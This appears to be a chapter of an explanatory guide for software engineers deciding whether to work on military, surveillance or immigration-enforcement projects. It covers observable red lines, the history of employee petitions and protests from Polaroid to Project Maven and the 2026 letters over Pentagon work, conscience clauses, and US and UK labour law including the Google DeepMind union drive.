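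The wording of a condition affects how well it protects an engineer. "We will take your preferences into account" leaves the decision with the manager, while "You may decline a transfer to any project for ICE, and we will offer you another post at the same pay" gives her a specific commitment to cite. A public statement protects her less than a term in her own contract. NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump's 'Tech Force'* reports that Palantir's head of talent called joining Tech Force "entirely voluntary" for its staff, but an employee could not rely on that statement if the policy changed.

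Government agencies have less room to bargain. War Force applicants can state where they would like to work, but the notice does not guarantee it and tells them to confirm other conditions with the hiring agency. Neither the Office of Personnel Management's mission engineer post nor an ICE investigative post in Virginia listed on USAJOBS has union representation, so a newcomer to either would have to negotiate alone. Her best option is to get an email from the hiring manager that names the office and the project. The email may not bind the agency, but she can use it to tell whether the job has changed.

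Employers rarely give an individual engineer a veto over a client's use of the product, a promise never to take on a certain customer, or control over where her code is used later, so she should decide on the offer as if she will get none of these. Her legal rights after she joins are a separate question, and she should not assume that a written promise protects her job.

### Writing red lines

A red line is useful only if the engineer can tell when someone has crossed it. Each vague line below expresses a real concern, but she could argue for years about whether anyone had crossed it.

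| Vague line | Observable line | Where she would see it |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse of personal data | The system begins to take in voter records | List of data sources |
| Only dangerous people | In any quarter, fewer than half the packages name someone with a criminal conviction | Quarterly count |
| No spying on protesters | The database gains a label for people who watch or film officers | Database design |
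| No weapons work | An office that selects targets sends the team a request | Team's task list |

An engineer who had promised to leave if ICE spied on protesters would have had to settle a factual dispute before acting on that promise. Fischler (2026), in *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*, describes people who say the department used technology to identify them and then took away benefits such as faster airport screening. ICE has repeatedly denied using its databases against protesters, which Cushing (2026), in *ICE*, notes with open disbelief. A condition about a database label would be easier to apply because the engineer could check the label herself.

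She should write down what she will do and by when. She might write, "If voter records appear in the list of sources, I will object in writing within a week, and resign if they are still there after 60 days." The delay gives the employer a chance to explain. ICE might be using the records to avoid arresting citizens, and she may decide that this is a good reason. Someone who refuses a job can also write down what would change their mind. Imran could note that he would apply to War Force again if the country ended a war he opposes.

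She could sensibly hold her first review six months after starting, when she knows the work but has not had long to get used to it. On a two-year term, she should hold another before the agency offers an extension.

She also needs enough money to leave. Suppose she spends $4,500 a month and expects to take five months to find another job, so she needs $22,500. If she would also have to repay a $10,000 relocation bonus for leaving early, she needs $32,500. Saving $2,500 a month, she would have that in 13 months, or the smaller amount in nine if she declined the bonus. Until then her threat to resign is weak, so she may do better to decline it. An engineer whose visa depends on her job should find out before accepting how long she could stay in the country after resigning.

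Finally, she should give a copy of the list to someone outside the firm whose income does not depend on it. A friend who shares all her opinions is a poor choice, because she needs someone who will notice when she is making excuses or about to resign over a rumour. On each review date, that person should ask whether anything on the list has happened and, if so, what she will do about it.

### How red lines fail

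Even an observable line fails if the engineer moves it when the client reaches it. An engineer working on ICE's data in 2026 might have accepted the Medicaid records, then the commercial data, then the voter records, because each added only one source. A limit on the total, such as "no more than two new sources since I joined", guards against this.

The engineer can also make a rule that she will change a line on her list only on a review date, and never after someone has crossed it. If she wants an exception, she should have to explain it in writing to the person who holds the list. Some exceptions will be justified, since people learn things in a job that they could not have known beforehand. But if she decides that every line she reaches was a mistake, the list is not restraining her.

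Setting lines is harder for work she is not cleared to see, because she would never see its use cross one. She can set lines about related things that she can observe. In the third offer, these might be a request to remove a safety filter, a new clause in the published contract, or a military test appearing among the tasks her team trains the model to do. She can also decide to ask for a move if she has had her clearance for six months and nobody will tell her which unit receives her work.

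These substitutes will miss some misuse. An engineer who cannot accept that should decline the job at the start, as Imran does, because no later review will give her the information she lacks.

Secrecy also limits what she can tell the person who holds her list. The lines on it must not include classified or confidential details, and for some projects even confirming that a particular line has been crossed could reveal a secret. In that case she should say only whether she is staying or leaving.

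## Petitions, walkouts and open letters inside companies

An engineer can object alone when a client crosses one of her red lines, but a manager can fairly safely ignore one person. Since 1970, groups of staff have signed letters, walked out, occupied offices and spoken to reporters to change what their employers sell to governments. Some succeeded, but even then the client could usually get the technology elsewhere.

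### Polaroid and South Africa's passbooks

In the autumn of 1970, Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams were leaving for lunch when they noticed a South African identity card on display. South Africa's apartheid government made Black people over 16 carry a passbook with their photograph, fingerprints and employer's name, and jailed many who broke the pass laws. According to Thompson's *The Labour of Solidarity*, the two went to a library and confirmed that the government was using Polaroid's cameras and film to make the passbooks.

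They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. On 8 October the group demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, according to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*. It also wanted the company to give money from its business there to African liberation movements. Its members put up flyers at staff entrances, held rallies and called for a worldwide boycott. Hunter testified at the United Nations. Polaroid had more than 10,000 American workers, but accounts of the campaign name only three members.

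Polaroid first answered that an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, sold its products in South Africa. It then sent a delegation to the country and, in January 1971, banned all sales to the South African government and promised better pay and training at its distributors, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971) quotes a February memo in which the company threatened to dismiss any employee who publicly supported the boycott. Two weeks later Polaroid fired Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales. Williams had already left. Most accounts say Polaroid fired him too, but the company said he had resigned, according to Boston Art Review.

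A year after the first demands, Polaroid was still supplying its distributor, Frank & Hirsch. Rubenzahl, who supported the boycott, had called the ban on government sales a ruse because the distributor could pass the products on to the government. In 1977 a *Boston Globe* reporter revealed that it was doing so. Polaroid's managers denied knowing. That November they cut all business ties with South Africa, which made Polaroid the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*.

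Polaroid made about $300,000 a year in South Africa, or roughly 0.4 per cent of its 1969 profits. Leaving would have cost it almost nothing, but it left only after seven years and a newspaper investigation. The campaign may have had more effect on other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, argues that Polaroid's response made other American firms question their presence in South Africa and inspired students to demand that their universities sell shares in such firms.

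### What Project Maven did

American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (April 2017) ordered a new team to automate part of the work, beginning with the campaign against Islamic State. People would label objects in existing footage to train an algorithm, which would then find and classify similar objects in new footage and alert an analyst.

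Special forces in Somalia found an early version of the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The software later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract held through a smaller contractor. Executives told staff the deal was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google Cloud later described the work as "low-res object identification" and said its main aim was saving lives. Both descriptions may be true, but analysts could use the same detections to choose whom to attack.

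### The Maven letter and Google's retreat

Most Google employees learned about the contract from Gizmodo and The Intercept in March 2018. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,000, or about one in twenty of the 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of support.

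The employees objected to Maven on business as well as moral grounds, warning in their letter that it would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent". *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reproduces part of the letter.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google did not, and it kept working on Maven until March 2019.

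Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the ban on warfare technology staff had wanted.

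### Who took over Maven

In early 2019 a Google executive emailed staff that an unnamed company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. According to Kraus, the military also kept using the algorithms Google had built, and another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work.

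Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which displays the detections on a map alongside other intelligence and lets an officer choose a target and order a strike. The Pentagon raised the value of Palantir's contract for it from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. In 2022 American officers used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of Russian targets, up to 267 in one day. In 2026 it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

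The protest therefore changed Google's business much more than the Pentagon's, but critics still thought it did real damage. In June 2018, The Star's *Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* called the decision a defeat for national security and for efforts to limit civilian casualties. Tadjdeh, in *Google Versus The Pentagon*, reported that current and former defence officials feared "disastrous effects".

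One member of the Maven team made a more specific accusation about an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Maven was not used in the strike, and he wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. This could be true only if the protest caused the delay and the software would have recognised the civilians in time. The protest may not have delayed the project much, because Google's algorithms stayed in use after the company left, and nobody can know whether the software would have recognised the civilians. But a Google engineer who opposed Maven went too far the other way when she complained that people never say how such software saves lives, since it could warn an operator that a child is beside the target.

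### The end of the weapons pledge

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which its pledge allowed. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, the company removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own rules, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. The company now promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Fortune (2025) noted that by then AI companies in the United States also had fewer obligations to the government.

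The argument about democracies reasonably supports selling to their armies, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance, which ruled out only the kind that violated international norms. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the change. The employees who won the pledge in 2018 had no way to enforce it, because it was a company policy that managers could rewrite without asking anyone.

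### Microsoft's bid for JEDI

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud computing contract. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

Microsoft stayed in the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract. An open letter from "employees of Microsoft" asked the company not to bid and asked how workers would know whether their work was aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An open letter to Microsoft*. The letter gave no names or count of signers, and Microsoft told a newspaper that it could not verify who had written it, Gizmodo reported. The letter appeared a few hours after bids were due, according to FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft*.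 Meeting its request would by then have meant withdrawing a bid, which is harder to persuade a company to do than not bidding in the first place.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied two weeks later that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology. He also argued that nobody could expect wise rules on military AI if the people who knew most about it withdrew from the conversation, according to Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018). In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), Smith offered to help employees move to other work if they objected to a project, but this gave staff no say over the contract.

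A year later Microsoft won JEDI. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021 after long legal challenges, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, and replaced it with the contract that Microsoft later shared with Google, Amazon and Oracle.

### Immigration and face recognition, 2018–2019

In early summer 2018, the Trump administration was separating children from parents who had crossed the border illegally. Staff at three large companies objected to helping the agencies involved.

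By 19 June, more than 100 Microsoft employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the separations cruel but said Microsoft provided only email, calendars and document storage. The company kept the contract. At Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, more than 650 people asked the company to reconsider its work for the border agency. Salesforce also kept its contract, but within a year it opened an office for the ethical use of technology.

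By October 2018, about 450 Amazon employees had signed a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE used. Amazon refused and was still selling face recognition to police a year later. It stopped those sales only in June 2020, when politicians and civil rights groups were also pressing it to do so.

Two smaller contracts caused disputes in 2019. In June, 547 employees of the online furniture shop Wayfair signed a letter against a $200,000 sale of beds and other furniture for a camp holding migrant children. Several hundred walked out of the Boston headquarters. Wayfair replied that it would sell to any customer acting lawfully, and gave $100,000 to the Red Cross. In October, employees of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, objected to renewing an ICE licence worth about $200,000. Fortune (2019)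 reported that GitHub's chief executive kept ICE as a customer and promised $500,000 to charities that help immigrants.

### No Tech for Apartheid

In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees signed an anonymous public letter against Project Nimbus, their companies' cloud contract with Israel. The campaign that followed, No Tech for Apartheid, called on both companies to cancel the contract. Support grew after Israel began its war in Gaza in October 2023, in response to Hamas's attack.

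On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day. A week later the campaign put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its offices, while the campaign said some had only been nearby. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

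A month later, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 per cent of the lab, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Google did not end them. A year after the dismissals, Nimbus was still running and Google had dropped its weapons pledge.

Google's managers had a fair complaint about the sit-ins, since few employers would let protesters occupy an executive's office. But the company had declined to act on years of letters, so the protesters had some reason to think politer methods were useless.

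### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure, its cloud service. He told In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that he had not known his work was contributing to Israel's operations in Gaza. He helped start No Azure for Apartheid, which called on Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus, and Microsoft dismissed him the next day. By the campaign's count, about 1,500 staff had signed its petition by 2025. Members also lost their jobs for interrupting company events, including Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration.

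In May 2025 Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported on recordings of Palestinians' calls held by Israel's Unit 8200, and Microsoft ordered a new review. Later that month protesters set up a camp on Microsoft's campus, where police arrested 18 people, and others occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four more employees. On 25 September it cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

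The press report was the immediate cause of Microsoft's action. Protests had gone on for more than a year without changing the company's position, but Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the article, and Smith publicly thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have found itself. Employees helped to produce the report, however, because the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. The protests also made the story harder for Microsoft to ignore. They probably would not have been enough on their own, but it is harder to know whether the report would have been.

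The protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but the company withdrew only certain services from one unit, Unit 8200, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

### The letters of 2026

After federal immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, hundreds of workers from several technology companies signed a letter urging their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE. In February, hundreds of Google employees asked their company to disclose and end its work for ICE and the border agency. They had to ask for disclosure because a cloud company can supply an agency through another contractor without its own staff knowing.

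The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to a different kind of letter the same month. In "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to adopt Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The Next Web counts about 800 signatures from Google and 100 from OpenAI. Nolan (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Its writers hoped to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other, but OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Tighter terms followed, though OpenAI's staff cannot take all the credit because customers were boycotting ChatGPT by then.

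On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed as individuals and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness. A court brief can have an effect without an employer's agreement, but the courts later reached opposite conclusions about the two designations, and nothing shows that the brief swayed either court.

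On 27 April more than 580 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. A third of them asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. More than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter against using the lab's models for weapons. Google signed the classified agreement that week. By 4 May the April letter had around a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan. The closest Google came to replying was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly mention the agreement.

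### When protest worked

Neither the share of staff who signed nor the value of the contract explains the results well.

| Campaign | Staff signatures | Approximate share of workforce | Value of contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Over 4,000 (2018) | 5% | $9 million at first | Google let it lapse |
| Salesforce, border agency | Over 650 (June 2018) | 2% | Not public | Kept |
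| Microsoft, ICE | Over 100 (June 2018) | 0.1% | $19.4 million | Kept |
| Wayfair, migrant camp | 547 (June 2019) | 4% | $200,000 | Kept |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus | About 400 (October 2021) | Under 0.1% | $1.2 billion | Kept |
| Microsoft, Israeli military | About 1,500 (2025) | 0.7% | Not public | Some services withdrawn |
| Google, classified work | About 1,000 (May 2026) | 0.5% | Not public | Signed |

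Wayfair's staff were nearly as united as Google's had been over Maven, and they objected to a far smaller sale, but they failed to stop it. Google had more to fear from its employees because it was competing for a small number of AI researchers who could easily find other jobs, and it thought the dispute was hurting its reputation with them. Wayfair, a furniture retailer, could more easily replace the people who left. Maven's opponents also had good timing, because Google could let the contract run out without breaking a promise to the Pentagon. The JEDI letter appeared too late to prevent a bid, and the reported terms of Nimbus would penalise Google and Amazon for withdrawing.

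Outside evidence helped in the two other partial successes. Polaroid and Microsoft both had rules against what their customer was doing, and the *Globe* and the *Guardian* supplied proof that the customer had broken them. The companies could then withdraw without conceding that their critics had been right about everything else. An engineer who cannot get a contract cancelled may still do some good by persuading the company to adopt a clear rule for customers, since a reporter or an auditor may one day find a breach.

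These few well-known cases may give a misleading picture, since reporters rarely hear about a manager who drops a bid because three valued engineers objected.

### Why employees have less leverage

The share of Google's staff who signed fell by about 90% between the Maven letter and the 2026 letter. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, attributes the drop to layoffs and cost-cutting, which make people more afraid of losing their jobs. The anonymous signatures support her explanation. But layoffs don't explain as well why Google ignored the people who did sign, since many were senior researchers whom rivals would have hired.

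She also thinks that companies expect AI to replace some engineers. CSIS notes that many technology companies say AI agents now do most of their software development under human supervision. If agents can take over the work of someone who resigns, the employer has less reason to fear a threat to resign. This is already a serious problem for engineers who write routine code, but less so for the people who design the models, at least for now.

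Google has also made it harder for staff to organise. According to Laura Nolan, it closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after Maven. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the 2026 letter. If only a quarter of staff had heard of it, and the rest would have signed at the same rate, a letter that reached everyone would have collected about 4,000 signatures. That would match the Maven letter, but the workforce had more than doubled since then, to about 190,000. Closed forums could therefore explain much of the decline, but probably not all of it. Some opponents of military work had left by 2026, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have changed other people's minds.

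Managers now point out that OpenAI, xAI and others have signed similar agreements. But rivals' willingness cannot by itself explain the change, because they were just as willing in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's part of Maven. Since then, the government has shown that it will punish a company for refusing. Google's executives had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic two months before they signed.

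The money at stake has also grown. If each resignation costs a company $500,000 in recruitment and lost work, a hundred resignations would cost $50 million. That is more than five times the value of Google's first Maven contract, but only a twentieth of the value of a $1 billion contract. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for a single group working on autonomous warfare. The size of this market and the treatment of Anthropic probably explain why Google held firm in 2026 better than layoffs do, because they changed what the company stood to lose by giving in.

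### Whether a minority of staff should decide

Many people think it is wrong for a few thousand employees to influence how a country defends itself. Nobody elected them, and many of Google's engineers are not American citizens. Smith told Microsoft's staff in 2018 that the company would raise its concerns about military AI through the country's "civic and democratic processes", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft response*. During the Anthropic dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

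Signers can reply that they were trying to change their employer's policy, not the nation's. Google's executives are unelected too, and they decide which contracts to bid for every year, usually based on profit. If a company may turn down military work because the margins are poor, it may presumably also do so because its staff object. The Pentagon was still free to hire another contractor for Maven, and it did so.

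This reply is weaker when a letter asks several companies to refuse together. Only a handful of firms can supply the most capable AI models. If all of them had done what "We Will Not Be Divided" asked, the Pentagon could not have bought such models for the uses they refused, whatever Congress or the voters wanted. Its signers could still say that Congress had never clearly approved those uses and could pass a law if it wanted them. But they would have been limiting the government, at least until Congress passed such a law, and they would need to defend that limit to citizens as well as to their managers.

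Employees who disagree with a protest also have an interest in its result. At Google in 2018, nineteen out of twenty employees did not sign the letter against the company's military work. Probably some agreed with the letter but feared for their careers, some wanted the military work, and many had no strong view. A company could find out how many held each view with an anonymous vote. Neither side could then claim to speak for everyone who had kept quiet, though the result would not show whether the contract was right.

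## Refusing a task, forming a union, resigning and speaking out

An engineer whose petition has failed, or whose colleagues would never sign one, can still ask for different work, join a union, resign, or reveal what the client is doing. Each step usually has worse consequences for her than the one before. The law protects her less than many engineers assume, and it differs between the United States and Britain. She should talk to an employment lawyer before doing anything riskier than asking for a transfer.

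### Asking for other work

An engineer who wants to refuse a task does best to ask early, before the team depends on her, and to object to the task rather than to the company's morals. A manager can fairly easily agree to a request like "I'd rather not work on the air force's person detector, but I can take over the mapping code". The engineer should confirm the agreement by email.

Few technology companies publicly promise to grant such requests, though Microsoft offered in 2018 to help objectors find other work. Several people refusing together can have more effect than one person refusing alone. In 2018 some respected engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, declined to build an "air gap" feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. Google's models now run on air-gapped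 Pentagon networks, so the refusal delayed the work by some years at most.

Most American employers can dismiss someone for refusing a lawful task. The main exception is for religion. Federal law requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate religious beliefs, and moral convictions held as strongly as religious ones, unless doing so would impose a substantial cost. An objection to one president's foreign policy probably would not qualify.

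Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry until his employer closed the department and moved him to one that built tank turrets. He asked to be laid off, the company refused, and he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment pay. Another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets, and Thomas himself was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank. But in 1981 the Supreme Court held that judges should not decide whether the distinction he drew was reasonable. The ruling entitled him to unemployment benefits but did not give him a right to other work.

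Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, if they are serious, coherent and compatible with other people's rights. In 2009 a judge gave pacifism as an example. A pacifist may still have to work on a military project, because an employer can defend a rule that applies to everyone by showing that it is a proportionate way to run the business.

### What a conscience clause would say

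A conscience clause lets an employee decline certain work on moral grounds without punishment. Medicine has the best-known examples. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets people refuse to participate in an abortion except in an emergency. Two Glasgow midwives who ran a labour ward argued that the Act also let them refuse to supervise the staff who performed abortions. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the clause covers only hands-on work.

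By that standard almost no software engineer participates in an air strike, so a clause for engineers has to define the work by its product or customer. It might read:

> An employee may decline, in writing, any task done mainly for a weapons, targeting, surveillance or deportation customer. The company will offer her comparable work at the same pay within 30 days, and will not count the refusal against her in reviews, promotions or redundancies. She will first fix any fault that puts people in immediate danger, then hand over her work properly. An independent person will settle disputes about what this clause covers.

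The word "mainly" is the clause's weak point. Someone who improves a general model for all the company's customers could not use the clause, but if the company deleted the word, she could refuse almost everything she was hired to do.

Refusing a task also adds to colleagues' work. If three people on a team of ten decline a task that takes a fifth of the team's time, the other seven must spend about 29 per cent of their time on it instead of 20. A company might still gain from letting engineers decline, since it keeps good engineers and staffs the project with willing ones. Because the project is still staffed, a conscience clause does little for anyone who wants to stop it.

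### Protesting together

In 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, found that an engine awaiting repair belonged to the Chilean air force, whose jets had bombed the presidential palace during the previous year's coup. He refused to work on it, and his fellow union members backed him. Four engines sat at the plant until 1978, when somebody removed them at night. Rolls-Royce could have replaced Fulton, but his replacement would have needed help from workers who had agreed not to touch the engines.

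American labour law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, so it excludes many senior engineers. The Supreme Court has accepted that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but only if those issues are connected closely enough to their interests as employees. A letter about unpaid overtime on a military project clearly qualifies, but one asking the company to drop the Pentagon as a customer may not, because it concerns what the company sells and to whom.

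Some of the workers Google fired after the 2024 sit-ins against Project Nimbus told the National Labor Relations Board that their protest was directly connected to their working conditions. That argument is stronger for workers whose own code was used for the contract than for those who objected only as citizens. Occupying an office weakens either group's case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers may fire workers who seize the workplace.

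Engineers who want legal protection would therefore do better to ask for a right to transfer off military work than for an end to the contract, because a right to transfer is a condition of their own employment. They can ask for both, but they should not disguise one demand as the other.

British law makes a similar distinction. A union can lawfully call a strike only over a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was a political protest. But Lord Denning suggested that there might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. The House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn every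 political dispute into a trade dispute by drafting a contract term. Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute.

### How a British union wins recognition

An employer that recognises a union agrees that it can bargain for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. A union requests recognition by writing to the employer, which has ten working days to respond. The employer can refuse but offer talks, and the two sides then have 20 working days to negotiate, which they may extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition.

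The Central Arbitration Committee may first have to decide who is in the bargaining unit. United Tech and Allied Workers, the branch that represents DeepMind's staff, has also been seeking recognition for the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia case went to a hearing in October because the two sides could not agree about managers. The committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025-26* records 76 recognition applications, up from 63 the year before. The committee decided the unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

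Union recognition can be slow. The Communication Workers Union applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled against the union more than a year later in its *Recognition Decision* (2026).

According to the government notice *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026), the Employment Rights Act 2025 simplifies union recognition and gives unions a right of access to workplaces. It also removes the rule that a union needed votes from at least 40 per cent of the bargaining unit, on top of a majority of those voting.

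### The Google DeepMind union

In April 2026, as Google prepared to sign its classified agreement with the Pentagon, CWU members at Google DeepMind in London voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking union recognition. Only existing union members took part, although headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the general staff had not voted. The union did not give the number of voters, so the result shows that its members were united but not how many colleagues agreed with them.

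On 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. The staff wanted Google to restore its pledge against weapons and abusive surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger protection for whistleblowers as a demand. According to the CWU, the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Anyone who did this without both a lawful ballot and a genuine trade dispute would risk dismissal.

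Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a Google spokesperson presents the request as an ordinary workplace matter of bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday". Google also said it had always valued constructive dialogue with employees. It defended the Pentagon agreement by pointing to work such as logistics, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure.

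The talks had not brought recognition by the start of December. The unions had warned in May that they would go to the Central Arbitration Committee if Google did not recognise them. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same two unions over Google UK, and six months after it was published Google still recognised no union in Britain. In November the company did let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under the new right of access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

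Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that about 1,200 London staff would soon vote, and that the unions would need only a simple majority of those voting. If 600 people vote, the unions need 301 votes. Under the old 40 per cent rule, they would have needed 480 of the 1,200. Organisers hope more than half the staff will vote, because a narrow win on a low turnout would give them less authority in negotiations.

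DeepMind's management has told staff that they may negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Statutory recognition requires an employer to bargain only over those three subjects, but an employer and a union can agree to bargain over others. Recognition would therefore give staff a formal way to ask for a conscience clause, though Google would be free to refuse.

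Being hard to replace gives the organisers their best chance of getting more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing researchers. Of the staff's main demands, a right of refusal is probably the easiest to win, because Google could grant it without giving up any customers, whereas restoring the weapons pledge would conflict with agreements the company has already signed.

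### Resigning quietly or in public

An engineer who resigns usually loses any unvested shares, and often her claim to unemployment pay. British contracts commonly require one to three months' notice, while many American ones require none. A departing engineer should take no documents, because even a harmless file lets the company talk about theft instead of her objection.

Someone who leaves quietly keeps her references and avoids a fight, and she can still tell her manager and trusted colleagues why she is going. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the BBC found other DeepMind staff who had left or were preparing to leave. People outside Google cannot trace any change there to those departures, though they may concern a personnel department that keeps count.

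At least five people left AI companies in 2026 over military work and said so publicly. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. OpenAI had already announced tighter surveillance terms by then, so her resignation cannot have caused them.

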